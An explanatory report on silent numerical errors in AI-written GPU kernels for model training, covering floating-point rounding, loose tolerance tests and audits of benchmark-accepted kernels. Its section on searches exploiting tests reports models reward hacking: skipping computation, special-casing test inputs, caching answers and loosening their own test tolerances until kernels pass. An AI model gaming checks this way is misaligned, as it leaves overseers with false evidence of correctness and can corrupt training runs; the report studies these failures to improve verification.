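# Detecting subtle numerical errors in AI-written machine-learning infrastructure code

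## How does AI-written code enter model training, and what counts as a silent numerical error?

Training a large neural network means repeating one calculation, the training step, many thousands of times on a large number of chips. Most of the arithmetic runs in kernels, small programs that each carry out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on a graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip. Specialists used to write kernels by hand, but AI systems now write a growing number of them and much of the surrounding code.

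A silent numerical error is a wrong result, caused by code, that doesn't stop the program and looks plausible next to the surrounding values. For example, AI-written infrastructure code can return 0.731 where the right answer is 0.742. Other failures are easier to notice because the program crashes or the output fills with infinities. Silent errors are hard to detect because even a correct kernel returns something slightly different from the exact answer, since chips store numbers with a limited number of digits. Much of the work of detection is telling these expected differences from errors caused by the code.

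### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of examples, which for a language model are usually passages of text. In the forward pass, the model turns the batch into predictions, layer by layer. A typical layer multiplies its input x by a matrix of weights W, the numbers that training adjusts, to compute y = Wx. Operations that need less compute surround the multiplication. A normalisation rescales each row of numbers to a standard size, and an activation applies a simple curve to each number. Finally, a loss function compares the predictions with the right answers and returns a single number, the loss, which is larger when the predictions are worse.

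The backward pass runs from the loss back to the first layer and computes each weight's gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that weight changes. For the layer y = Wx, if g is the gradient of the loss with respect to y, then the gradient with respect to W is gxᵀ, and the layer passes Wᵀg to the previous layer. Most forward operations therefore need a matching backward operation. An error in the backward operation doesn't change that step's predictions, but it corrupts the gradients used to update the weights.

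Large runs split each batch across many chips, so the chips must next exchange and average their gradients. The optimiser then updates the weights, in the simplest case by W ← W − ηG, where G is the averaged gradient and η is the learning rate, a small number. Widely used optimisers such as Adam also keep running averages of past gradients, so a wrong gradient also affects later updates.

Researchers seldom write this arithmetic directly. They describe the model in a framework such as PyTorch, which works out the backward pass and decides which kernel to launch and when. Some kernels come from chip vendors' libraries. People or AI systems write others in CUDA, NVIDIA's programming language for its GPUs, or in Triton, a higher-level language that runs on several makers' chips. A compiler then translates these kernels into machine code. *KernelEvolve* (KernelEvolve Team, 2025), a paper from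 Meta, describes how the Triton compiler turns the source into a platform-independent intermediate form, then into a form specific to one family of chips, then into the general-purpose code of the LLVM compiler project, and finally into machine code for NVIDIA GPUs, AMD GPUs or Meta's own MTIA accelerators.

Numbers can change at each of these levels. Framework code can divide a sum of gradients by the wrong count, and a kernel can read from the wrong place in memory. The compiler alters results even when it works as intended. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026), a study of how to test low-precision kernels, points out that Triton translates 32-bit division into a fast instruction with a larger permitted error than correctly rounded division.

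### How much of this code AI writes

Large laboratories have begun to publish figures on AI-written code, but they use different units. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing states that its model Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code contributions in September 2026. The average engineer produced more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024. Montoro (2026), in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, notes that the company does not define a contribution, which could be a line, an edit or a set of changes, and does not give the share of generated code that reaches production without human changes. The prospectus also says that Claude reviews code, runs experiments and processes training data. The same model can therefore write and review a piece of code, and can miss the same errors both times.

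A month earlier, Anthropic had used a measure that reflected Claude's responsibility for the work more than the volume of code it wrote. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version* that Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development in August, up from none in February. Leading meant completing most of a task from a high-level prompt under human supervision. Claude "collaborated" on about 90% of the work, doing large chunks under close human direction. The prospectus's figure of 90% of code therefore does not imply that AI wrote that code without human direction.

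*Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. In January, the largest use of those agents was research and infrastructure code, and that use has grown since. More than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

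The AI-written share of new code at Google rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by the fall of 2025 and then to 75%, with human developers reviewing it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. Those figures cover the whole company, most of whose software has nothing to do with training models. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, reports no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, but finds that some components are becoming automated while humans remain involved. By late November, Google DeepMind chief Koray Kavukcuoglu was describing recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors, as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*,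 2026). Both statements can be true, because a lab may hand over much of its coding and debugging to AI before its overall pace visibly changes. That handover is what matters for numerical errors.

These figures don't separate kernels from other code, such as web pages or billing systems. *KernelEvolve* provides better evidence on kernels. It is an engineering account of a system that Meta runs continuously to write Triton kernels for recommendation models, which choose the advertisements and posts to show. Hundreds of models use these kernels, in both training and inference (the use of a model after training).

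Meta automated kernel writing because every operation needs a separate kernel for each type of chip, and each kernel takes an expert two to eight weeks. New chip generations also arrive every 12 to 18 months and make the old optimisations obsolete. The team reports that automation cuts weeks of work to hours, and the kernels run 1.25 to 17 times as fast as their baselines. The 17-fold gain came from a backward-pass kernel for RMSNorm, a common normalisation, but most of the other production cases concern inference. The models are also recommendation models, not large language models. The paper therefore shows that AI-written kernels are in production, but not how widely they are used in language-model training.

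The way the system searches deserves attention. A language model (Claude 4.5, GPT-5 or one of Meta's own) proposes a kernel. An automatic harness compares its output with that of a reference implementation, a slower and trusted version of the same operation written in PyTorch. Each candidate v then gets the score

F(v) = t_PyTorch / t_Triton,

the running time of the PyTorch version, after PyTorch's own compiler has optimised it, divided by the running time of the new kernel. A candidate that crashes or fails the accuracy check scores zero. The search picks promising candidates, asks the model for variations on them and repeats, for up to hundreds or thousands of rounds. Correctness is a gate in this design and speed is the prize. Between two kernels that both pass, the faster one wins, even if it is faster because it skipped some arithmetic that the check happened not to exercise. The kernels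 can be no more trustworthy than the gate.

Public benchmarks for AI-written kernels mostly test forward passes, though training also needs backward passes. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) drew the 235 kernel-writing problems in *SOL-ExecBench* from 124 AI models, and 189 of them cover forward passes while 46 cover backward passes. They compare seven kernel benchmarks, including their own, and credit only theirs with full coverage of backward passes and one other with partial coverage. KernelBench, the widely used benchmark on which Meta's system passed all 250 problems it attempted, is among those with none.

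### Rounding, and why the order of addition matters

An acceptance test that required a new kernel to match the reference in every bit would routinely reject correct kernels because of how chips store numbers.

A floating-point format works like scientific notation in base two. It keeps a fixed number p of significant binary digits and a separate exponent that sets the scale. When a result needs more digits than the format has, the chip rounds it to the nearest value that fits. Shi writes this as

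fl(z) = z(1 + ε), with |ε| ≤ u = 2⁻ᵖ,

where z is the exact result, fl(z) the stored one and ε the relative rounding error. The bound u depends only on the format, so long as the number is not extremely close to zero or too large for the format to hold.

| Format | Largest relative rounding error, u | Typical use |
|---|---|---|
| fp64 | 2⁻⁵³, about 10⁻¹⁶ | trusted reference values |
| fp32 | 2⁻²⁴, about 0.000006% | running totals, row statistics |
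| fp16 | 2⁻¹¹, about 0.05% | weights and activations |
| bf16 | 2⁻⁸, about 0.4% | weights and activations |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 2⁻⁴, about 6% | inputs to matrix multiplications |

Both fp16 and bf16 use 16 bits, but bf16 gives more of them to the exponent, so it has the range of fp32 but coarser steps than fp16. The newest chips support a four-bit format whose only magnitudes are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with a scale factor shared by each small block of numbers.

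Rounding in bf16 can make a sum depend on the order of addition, even when every addition follows the rounding rule. Just above 1, neighbouring bf16 values are 1/128 apart, so 1 + 1/512 is only a quarter of the way to the next value, and the chip rounds it back to 1. Suppose a kernel has to add 1 and 512 copies of 1/512, for which the exact total is 2, and keeps its running total in bf16. If it starts from 1 and adds the copies one at a time, each addition rounds back to 1 and the answer is 1. If it adds the copies one at a time first and the 1 last, the total rises correctly to 0.5 and then stays there, because neighbouring values are now too far apart for another 1/512 to change it, and the answer is 1.5. If it adds the copies in pairs, then adds those sums in pairs, and so on, before adding the 1, nothing is lost and the answer is 2.

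In practice, kernels keep the running total, called the accumulator, in fp32 even when the inputs are bf16. With an fp32 accumulator, all three orders of summing the 513 numbers give exactly 2. But fp32 can still lose small addends, because its values just above 1 are about 0.00000012 apart and adding less than half that gap leaves the total unchanged. Summing a few thousand ordinary products in two different orders usually gives totals that differ in the last digits.

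GPUs make differences in the order of addition unavoidable. A fast kernel splits a long sum into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and then merges the partial totals. The best block size depends on the chip and the matrix shapes, and much of optimising a kernel is trying out block sizes. Two correct kernels for the same operation therefore tend to add numbers in different orders, and a single kernel may do so on two generations of GPU.

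For a sum of n products xᵢyᵢ, the classical worst-case bound on legitimate rounding error is nu/(1 − nu) times Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, the sum of the products' absolute values, where u is the unit roundoff. But rounding errors partly cancel, and a later analysis by Nicholas Higham and Theo Mary, which Shi builds on, treats them as random with mean zero. Under that assumption, the error grows with √n instead of n. For 4,096 products in fp32, the worst case is about 0.00024 times Σ|xᵢyᵢ|, while √n·u is about 0.000004, some 64 times smaller.

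Both bounds scale with the size of the terms, which may be much larger than the result. For example, adding 1,000 and −999.9 leaves 0.1, so a rounding error that is tiny relative to the inputs is up to 20,000 times larger relative to the answer. The error of a correct kernel therefore has no fixed limit as a percentage of the exact result.

Kernel tests nevertheless mostly use one. The usual tolerance test accepts a kernel if every output o lies close enough to the reference output r:

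|o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|.

Here atol is an absolute tolerance and rtol is a relative one. By default, PyTorch sets atol to 0.00001 for bf16, fp16 and fp32, and rtol to 0.016 for bf16, 0.001 for fp16 and 0.0000013 for fp32. If the reference is 1 in bf16, the test accepts anything from four representable values below it to two above it.

### Where rounding ends and error begins

Defining an error more precisely than a tolerance does requires specifying what the kernel was supposed to do. Shi does this with a reference program, which defines the mathematics, and a "precision plan", which lists every rounding the kernel may perform: the format of each stored intermediate, output and accumulator, and the accuracy of functions such as the exponential. The plan does not fix the order of addition or how the work is divided into blocks. The legal set for a given input is all the outputs that programs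 following the plan can produce from it.

An output outside the legal set is wrong, however close it comes. For example, a kernel might split a long sum across processing units and save the partial totals in bf16 to reduce memory traffic. Its formula is right, but it rounds where an fp32 plan does not, so it falls outside the class of correct implementations. On many inputs it will be less accurate than any implementation in that class. A search for faster kernels would find this kind of shortcut. Under this definition, a single run cannot expose a faulty kernel if the output happens to fall inside the legal set.

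Developers can reasonably choose different precisions for the same operation. Liger-Kernel, an open-source library of training kernels, lets users apply the weights of its RMSNorm kernel in either bf16 or fp32. The reference implementation can also be less accurate than the code being tested. For one element of that kernel's backward pass, an fp64 calculation gives about 0.00146491. Liger returned 0.00146484, while PyTorch's bf16 version, the natural reference for a test, returned 0.0018158, which is 24% off. A tolerance test against PyTorch would fail Liger's more accurate result. Disagreement with the reference is evidence of an error, but further checking is needed to determine which implementation is wrong.

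### Three origins of a wrong number

A wrong number may come from the chip. A defective or ageing processor can multiply two numbers and get the wrong product without reporting an error. Engineers call this silent data corruption, and data-centre operators have spent years learning to detect it.

The code may contain an honest mistake. For example, vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, had a kernel that processed text in fixed-size chunks and computed a memory position incorrectly. According to Shi, this corrupted the outputs whenever a sequence that carried over an earlier state began inside a chunk longer than one tile, the block of data the kernel handles at a time. The calculation did no harm in other cases, so extensive testing can miss this kind of fault.

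A numerical error may also arise because whoever wrote the code, human or machine, was aiming for something other than a correct kernel. When Lin and colleagues ran an AI optimiser on their benchmark problems, their checks flagged 14.5% of its submissions for reward hacking, which means gaming the evaluator instead of producing a faster kernel. Reward hacking is deliberate but not hostile, since any wrong numbers are a by-product of trying to raise the score. Sabotage is the narrower case in which a person or model introduces the error to damage or steer the result.

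A faulty chip usually causes errors only on its own machine, and often only some of the time. Mistaken code, given the same inputs, usually repeats the same error on every machine of the same type that runs it. Deliberately wrong code can also cause errors across machines, but its author can choose when they appear, for instance only on rare inputs or only outside a test.

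## Why do wrong kernels pass their tests, and how often?

Developers usually run a new kernel on a few random inputs of one fixed size and compare each output o with its reference output r using the tolerance test, |o − r| ≤ atol + rtol·|r|. A wrong kernel can pass if the right-hand side is large compared with the outputs, or if the inputs never trigger the fault. A model that searches for fast kernels can end up exploiting either weakness in the test.

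Much of the evidence comes from KernelBench, a set of 250 problems in which a language model has to write a faster equivalent of a PyTorch program. The programs comprise 100 single operations, 100 short chains of operations and 50 whole model architectures. In early 2025, many of the failures were easy to see. *KernelBench* (2025) reports that more than 70% of the kernels from ordinary language models were incorrect, compared with less than 55% from reasoning models. The difference came mainly from compile errors and crashes, while both groups struggled about equally to return the right values.

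The best models now make few obvious mistakes, such as writing kernels that don't compile. Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026), in *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, found that 68% of the kernels from a 32-billion-parameter open model failed to compile, while all of GPT-5.6's compiled. As these failures disappear, catching wrong kernels depends more on comparing their numerical outputs with a reference.

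### When all zeros would pass

Softmax turns a row of N numbers into positive weights that add up to 1:

yᵢ = exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ).

KernelBench's Softmax problem has 4,096 rows of 393,216 columns. The weights in each row sum to 1, so the average weight is about 0.0000025. *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* (Martínez and Sorensen, 2026) points out that the benchmark's current fp32 tolerance is 0.0001, about forty times the average weight.

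A kernel that fills its output with zeros will therefore always pass. The test inputs lie between 0 and 1, so each exponential lies between 1 and e, about 2.718. The sum of the exponentials is at least N, so no weight can exceed e/N, about 0.000007. Returning 0 therefore gives an error of at most 0.000007, well inside the allowance. Rerunning the test with new random inputs cannot expose the fault, because this bound holds for every possible draw.

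Martínez and Sorensen also found three faulty Softmax kernels that the test accepted. One lacked a barrier, the instruction that makes threads wait for each other before they read shared memory, so its result could depend on timing. Another skipped half the output positions in its final loop. The third wrote every value one position too far to the right. On a smaller matrix, where the correct weights are larger, the second and third kernels had errors of up to 0.00077 and 0.00065, which the same tolerance would reject.

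Their audit included kernels they had broken on purpose, but models have produced the same kind of failure unprompted. Agarwal and colleagues found two wrong Softmax kernels among their own results. The first applied Softmax separately to chunks of 1,024 numbers, so each row added up to 384 instead of 1. It ran 1.741 times as fast as the baseline, and the researchers treated it as their best result for two days. The second wrote only 0.3% of its output and had a measured speedup of 283 times. They investigated it only because that speed was physically impossible. At the 0.01 tolerance they used for bf16, a tensor of zeros passes 4 of the 60 problems they examined, and it still passes 2 at the fp32 tolerance.

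The tests allow larger relative errors as outputs get smaller. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) quantifies this for Softmax, whose outputs generally shrink as the number of columns grows. At KernelBench's original tolerance of 0.01, an output can pass while wrong by 39% of its value over 64 columns, and by 2,500 times its value over 393,216 columns.

The same tolerance can also reject correct kernels. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook matrix multiplication, which adds its products from left to right, to a problem where each output is the sum of about a million products. It failed, with a maximum difference of 53.5 from PyTorch. KernelBench's usual inputs lie between 0 and 1, so a million products would add up to about 262,000, although Martínez and Sorensen describe the outputs as being of order one. On that scale, 53.5 is an error of roughly 0.02%, and the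 test allows 0.01%. Switching to Kahan summation, which tracks the digits each addition loses and adds them back, changed only the rounding and reduced the difference to about 0.03.

Five model-written matrix multiplications failed for a related reason. On recent NVIDIA GPUs, Triton by default rounds fp32 inputs to the lower-precision TF32 format before multiplying them. The kernels failed at a tolerance of 0.0001, passed at 0.001, and passed the original test once the researchers turned on full fp32 multiplication. Many practitioners choose to use TF32, so these kernels used a different precision convention from the reference.

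### How tolerances become looser

Correct kernels often fail their tests. In Shi's experiments, 24% of the runs of correct Liger kernels failed under PyTorch's default tolerances. An engineer whose correct kernel fails can look for the source of the difference or raise the tolerance until the test passes.

Shi searched the full histories of 11 open-source kernel libraries, up to October 2026, for changes to test tolerances. The search flagged 125 commits as loosening a tolerance and 70 as tightening one. Shi checked a sample by hand and found that some were not real changes, more often among the tightenings. After correcting for this, Shi estimates that loosenings outnumbered tightenings by about 2.5 to 1. In the current versions of the libraries, 45% of the relative tolerances written into bf16 tests are at least as loose as PyTorch's default.

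Some tolerances are very large. One Liger test for a bf16 layer sets atol to 10,000, and AMD engineers have proposed replacing a fixed atol of 100 in tests of their own library. A tolerance that large may suit a layer whose outputs are huge, but it makes the test meaningless for outputs of ordinary size. We can't tell from the history of loosened tolerances how many of the changes hid a bug, since some tests really were too strict.

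At least one loose test did hide a bug. vLLM's kernels for Mamba2, a type of language model that carries a running state through the text, miscalculated a memory position, which corrupted some sequences that carried over an earlier state. Their test set both atol and rtol to 0.5 for most chunk sizes. At those tolerances, the test accepts anything from 0 to 2 when the right answer is 1, and it accepts zero for any right answer between −1 and 1.

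Besides having a loose tolerance, the test checked only one head and one channel of the output and left out the bf16 version of the case in which a server processes several requests together. The developers eventually fixed the offset, widened the test's coverage and cut the tolerance to between 0.005 and 0.01, but a second fault in the same part of the code remained until a later release.

### Faults that the test inputs never trigger

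Tightening the tolerance doesn't catch a fault that the inputs don't trigger. KernelBench draws most inputs from between 0 and 1. The activation function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so it leaves these inputs unchanged, and a kernel that omits it gives exactly the right answer. Softmax kernels normally subtract the largest number in each row before taking exponentials, to prevent overflow. A kernel without that step also passes, because exp(x) can't overflow when x is below 1.

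To measure how many faults KernelBench's official test misses, Du and colleagues added faults to verified CUDA kernels for 188 of the benchmark's problems. They applied simple rewriting rules, such as changing a plus to a minus, to produce 10,303 mutants, and kept the 7,384 whose faults they could expose with at least one valid input. The official test, which uses five random inputs and a tolerance of 0.01, missed 1,248 of these, or 16.9%. The share varied greatly with the kind of fault.

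| Kind of fault | Example | Mutants | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | plus changed to minus | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | two axes swapped | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | steps of a combined operation reordered | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | last, partly filled block dropped | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | barrier removed | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | running total kept in fp16 | 271 | 78.6% |

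Random inputs expose most arithmetic faults because every output depends on the arithmetic. Boundary faults often go undetected because the official test sizes divide evenly into blocks, so the code for leftover elements never runs. Tests miss synchronisation faults because small, regular workloads seldom produce the timing that triggers them.

The precision figure depends heavily on one rule, which produced 183 of the 271 precision mutants by rounding a result to fp16 before storing it. This changes most values by at most 0.05%, which many users would accept. The serious errors presumably come from values too large for fp16 to hold. More generally, the 16.9% figure measures the test rather than AI-written code, because the rules didn't generate faults in the same proportions as models do.

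Errors can also fade before they reach the output. When Du and colleagues put faults into 48 whole architectures, the official test missed at least 17.3% of the provably detectable ones. The miss rate varied widely by architecture. In VGG-19, a long chain of similar layers, the test missed 90% of all inserted faults, including some that may have been undetectable. In ResNet-18, which has frequent normalisation and branching, it missed only 11%. For two other architectures, the official fp32 reference differed from its own fp64 version by more than the tolerance, so no test of this type can determine whether an fp32 kernel is correct for those problems.

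Models write boundary faults like those in the table. *KernelBenchX* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel that was supposed to take the exponential of every number in a tensor and return the mean. GPU kernels process data in fixed-size blocks, and this one filled the unused places in the last block with zeros before taking the exponential. Since exp(0) is 1, each unused place added 1 to the total. With 1,000 standard normal inputs and a block of 1,024, the answer would be about 1.5% too high. With 1,024 inputs, there would be no unused places, so this error would not occur. The printed code has a second fault, because the first block resets the total to zero when other blocks may already have added to it.

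KernelBenchX contains 176 tasks in 15 categories and runs each kernel on both normally distributed data and data that includes rare values amplified 50 times. It compared five methods of generating Triton kernels. For the four that produced any correct kernels, between 16.8% and 50% of the kernels that compiled were correct. None of the 30 attempts at quantisation, which stores numbers as small integers with a scale factor, gave correct results, though many compiled. The type of operation predicted correctness better than the method did.

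These rates cover only errors that the benchmark caught, so they show how often models write plausible but wrong kernels, not how often such kernels go undetected. They also describe older systems. Two of the methods used DeepSeek-V3.2, and a third used a Claude model whose version the paper does not specify.

### An audit of 2,638 accepted kernels

*A Contract-Grade Verifier for LLM-Generated GPU Kernels* (Shah and Shrestha, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on how often wrong kernels pass. Shah and Shrestha retested kernels that another group had already accepted, using much more thorough tests.

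The kernels came from a public training set that Liu, Xu and colleagues made for *Dr. Kernel* (2026) to teach a smaller model to write Triton. OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote each kernel over five rounds, receiving test results and timings after each. Of the 8,920 final kernels, Shah and Shrestha selected 3,134 that perform operations such as matrix multiplication, normalisation and Softmax. They kept 2,638 of these after removing kernels that had no recorded speedup, had no floating-point inputs to vary, or failed because of the compiler or the test environment.

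The training set doesn't record correctness separately, so "accepted" here means that the original system recorded a speedup. Shah and Shrestha ran a copy of KernelBench's original test on the same kernels and 93.7% passed, so most of them met the field's usual standard.

Their verifier has twelve checks. The percentages below are shares of the kernels to which each check applied, and one kernel can fail several.

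| What the kernel must do | Kernels failing | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Return NaN and infinity exactly where the reference does | 868 | 34.2% |
| Match the reference on varied inputs, including zeros and very large or small numbers | 608 | 23.6% |
| Work at other input sizes | 420 | 18.1% |
| Keep an fp32 running total when the inputs are fp16 | 352 | 13.8% |
| Stay within a calculated rounding bound when the order of addition changes | 351 | 13.7% |
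| Work in fp32, fp16 and bf16 | 287 | 11.3% |
| Treat numbers extremely close to zero as the reference does | 238 | 9.3% |
| Handle an input designed to expose a bad order of addition | 136 | 5.3% |
| Return identical bytes in five repeated runs | 126 | 4.9% |
| Leave the output on the same device as the input | 45 | 1.8% |
| Compute correct gradients | not applicable | – |
| Fit the chip's limits on memory and registers | not applicable | – |

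Altogether, 1,639 kernels (62.1%) failed at least one check. Some of those failures depend on where the researchers set a tolerance, so they also counted the kernels that failed in a way that would count at any tolerance. These 1,043 kernels (39.5%) mishandled NaN or infinity, gave different outputs for the same input, reused memory that still held an earlier output, or failed to run.

The first of these faults accounts for most of the 39.5%. The check for it places infinities and NaNs ("not a number", the result of an undefined calculation such as 0/0) in the input and requires the kernel to pass them on as the PyTorch version does. Without this check, the 39.5% falls to 8.7%, or 229 kernels, and the 62.1% falls to 42.9%.

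The check is worth including because a NaN in the loss is one of the clearest signs that a training run has gone wrong, and a kernel that turns it into an ordinary number removes the warning. Each kernel was also meant to replace a particular PyTorch module, so that module's behaviour defines what is correct. But a kernel that fails only this check may still be accurate on finite inputs, and its developer may never have intended it to handle anything else. The 8.7% and the separate rows for values, sizes and running totals are therefore a better guide than the 39.5% to the risk of wrong numbers in an otherwise healthy run.

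KernelBench's original check missed most of these problems. It accepted 1,487 kernels that the twelve-part verifier rejected, and rejected only 14 that the verifier accepted. Even with the fp32 tolerance tightened from 0.01 to 0.0001, 1,263 kernels still passed the original check and failed the verifier. Most of the gap therefore comes from what the original check doesn't test rather than from its tolerance.

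A verifier this strict might reject good kernels. To check, Shah and Shrestha ran it on seven kernels of their own, and all seven passed after they added a missing input check to one. But they had used six of the seven to set the verifier's tolerances, which weakens this evidence. They also confirmed that the verifier rejected 19 kernels they had broken on purpose, and that their copy of KernelBench's test agreed with the original code on 98.5% of 1,030 kernels.

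They individually examined 31 kernels that KernelBench had accepted and their verifier had rejected. They judged 16 to be definitely broken, 8 to be faulty depending on the tolerance, and 7 to be outside the audit's scope. They drew the sample before applying all their filters and spread it across kinds of failure, so its proportions don't apply to the whole set, but it suggests that some rejections were arguable. One clear failure was an RMSNorm kernel that returned NaN for finite inputs of one million. Another was a matrix multiplication that returned the same block of memory on every call, which also explained its recorded speedup of about four times.

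The problem was milder in a second collection. Shah and Shrestha tested 213 CUDA kernels from an archive published by the company Sakana AI. The system that produced the kernels had marked them all correct, but 20.2% failed a check, not counting failures in number formats they weren't designed for. Most of the failing kernels could not handle a new input size, and only one returned wrong values in the check on varied inputs. The rates from the GPT-5 kernels therefore don't apply to every system.

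Neither collection says anything about backward passes, because the audited kernels compute only forward passes and the check on gradients never applied.

### Newer models

The best models of late 2026 do much better on benchmarks than GPT-5. *KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models in May 2026 on a stricter version of KernelBench, which added copies of the original inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01 and by −1, and set the fp32 tolerance to 0.001. The models solved between 87.9% and 98.4% of the problems, with GPT-5.5 scoring highest. The extra inputs affected results on about 14% of problems.

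These scores somewhat overstate the models' ability. Each model had five attempts at a problem and needed only one correct kernel. The input sizes also never changed, so the test could not reach the code for partly filled blocks, as Du and colleagues note.

More recent models get perfect scores on some tests. In *D2K-Bench* (2026), published in October, GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol each submitted kernels that passed on every workload of all 26 tasks. *JustGoal* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, gave an AI agent only a goal and let it write its own correctness test. Kernels from the main model, Claude Fable 5.1, ran faster than open-source libraries on 8 of 10 operations, counting only kernels that also passed the researchers' own separate test.

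The prompt in that experiment gave the agent one piece of numerical advice, which was to write a slow fp32 version first, measure how far the existing reference differed from it, and multiply that difference by a factor to get the tolerance. The tolerance is then based on a measured error rather than a number chosen by habit, but the agent still chooses the factor and the inputs.

A kernel that passes a test on its own can also fail in a larger program. *FastKernels* (2026) placed the best AI-written kernels into production inference systems, and only 20% of the winning sets ran correctly without changes. That figure doesn't separate wrong numbers from crashes or incompatible interfaces.

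None of these studies ran checks as broad as Shah and Shrestha's twelve on a large set of kernels from the newest models. Nearly 100% of those models' kernels pass the usual tests, but that pass rate doesn't show how many of the passing kernels are wrong.

### When the search exploits the test

The faults described so far could all be ordinary mistakes. But a search like Meta's, which keeps the fastest version that passes, also favors kernels that skip work the test doesn't check.

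*KernelBench v0.1*, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's account of revising its benchmark, describes kernels that passed without doing any computation. The test read their output from the same region of memory as the reference's answer, so the correct values were already there. Other submissions contained a CUDA kernel but never called it, or ran their work where the timer could not measure it. The lab reports that new exploits appeared after it fixed the known ones, and that they were often harder to detect.

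They recommend comparing each kernel's speed with the physical limit of the chip. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations, and an NVIDIA H100 can perform at most about 990 trillion bf16 operations per second. Any kernel that finishes this multiplication in less than 0.138 milliseconds must have skipped some of the work. This check catches the most extreme cases, but a kernel that skips 5% of the work can easily stay below the chip's maximum speed.

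Other groups have met similar behaviour:

- GPT-5.5 wrote a ReLU kernel that checked whether the input had the same shape as the test's. If so, it returned the input unchanged, which is correct for positive numbers, and scored a speedup of 374 times. Zhang and colleagues caught it by making the inputs negative.
- In *Agentic Kernel Optimization* (2026), a test reused the same inputs on every repetition. Kernels could store their first answer and return it again, and some reported speedups exceeded 1,000 times.
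- Liu and colleagues found exploits in about 10% of the code that an earlier model, AutoTriton, wrote for a set of KernelBench's single operations. One example they print never calls its kernel and skips the real computation when PyTorch is in training mode, the default.
- The coding agents that Martínez and Sorensen used to write formally verified kernels at first produced programs that simply called the PyTorch reference. Some wrote their own correctness tests, with tolerances adjusted until the kernels passed.

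In *Gaming Without an Attacker*, Gallego (2026) studied the process under more controlled conditions, giving 22 tasks in scientific computing and cryptography to Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 to program for Apple's GPUs. In each round, a model proposed a new version of a kernel, and the system kept it only if it was correct and faster than the current version on a few known configurations, such as particular input sizes. After 10 to 15 rounds, Gallego tested the winning kernel on a configuration not used in the search. The instructions required kernels to work for general settings and didn't encourage the models to exploit the test.

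The search produced 53 kernels that were at least 5% faster than the starting version. Sixteen of them, or 30%, did not keep that gain on the new configuration. In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 added a special path for the setting used in every measured configuration. The kernel then ran at 8.14 times its original speed on the measured configurations, but at 0.90 times its original speed on the new one.

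Most of the sixteen were slow rather than wrong. Gallego attributes nine to tuning for the known configurations at the expense of others, and three to methods that suited only the known data. Two were harmless because the hardware left no room for improvement. The remaining two gave wrong answers. One, by Gemini 3.1 Pro, was 36.5 times as fast as the original on the known configurations but contained an incorrect constant on a path that the search had never run. The study therefore found silent numerical errors in 2 of 53 cases, and all 53 came from one Apple chip, mostly with a single search per model and task.

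Its mathematical argument applies more widely. Suppose a search tests kernels on N randomly chosen configurations, and after each round the model learns only whether its new version won. After k rounds it has received k bits of information about the test. If B is the range of possible scores, then with probability at least 1 − β, the winner's measured score exceeds its true average by no more than

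r = B·√( ((k + 1)·ln 2 + ln(1/β)) / 2N ).

With 10 rounds, 3 configurations and β = 0.05, r is 1.33B, which is more than the whole range of scores, so the measured result guarantees nothing. Reducing r to a tenth of the range would take about 530 configurations. The guarantee is weaker still because Gallego's models received detailed timings rather than one bit per round. The paper also shows that a search can inflate its score at about this rate if its programs can recognise which configuration they are running on.

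This kind of error differs from both accident and sabotage because the same selection process rewarded both of the following kernels, whatever the model had intended. Sometimes the model plainly had the test in mind, as in the 8.14-fold case, where it described its special path as serving "the benchmark case". In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote a shared routine and doubled the measured speed, but made an untested mode about three times slower. It never mentioned that mode in its reasoning over ten rounds.

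Models can also tailor kernels to a test when they are given information about it. Three of Gallego's task descriptions accidentally revealed the final configuration, and some models wrote special code paths for it. When Gallego removed the information and repeated the search, the paths that relied on it disappeared. In the most striking case, the speedup on the final configuration fell from 2.31 times to 0.68 times, a slowdown. Zhang and colleagues found four genuine exploits among 453 kernels that had passed their stricter test and beaten PyTorch. All four disappeared when the models wrote new kernels without seeing the test inputs.

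Selection also changes where errors are likely to be. An accidental bug can be anywhere in a kernel, including in code the test covers. But over many rounds, the search discards kernels whose errors the test catches and keeps fast ones whose errors it misses, so passing the same test again is poor evidence that the winning kernel is correct.

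## Which tests find errors that a fixed tolerance misses?

Testing with new inputs can expose faults in code that the earlier inputs never ran. An error limit calculated for each input can also expose faults that a fixed tolerance would miss. Some checks need no reference implementation, because the mathematics of an operation determines how its outputs must relate to each other.

### Varied inputs and a more precise reference

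Sarkar (2026), in *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, built 24 small kernels, of which 15 were correct and nine contained a planted bug modelled on mistakes that language models make. One attention kernel lacked the factor 1/√D, which keeps its scores (sums of D products) at a reasonable size. An RMSNorm kernel divided each row by its mean square instead of the root of its mean square. A matrix multiplication overwrote its running total instead of adding to it. All nine buggy kernels passed a conventional test at a single input size.

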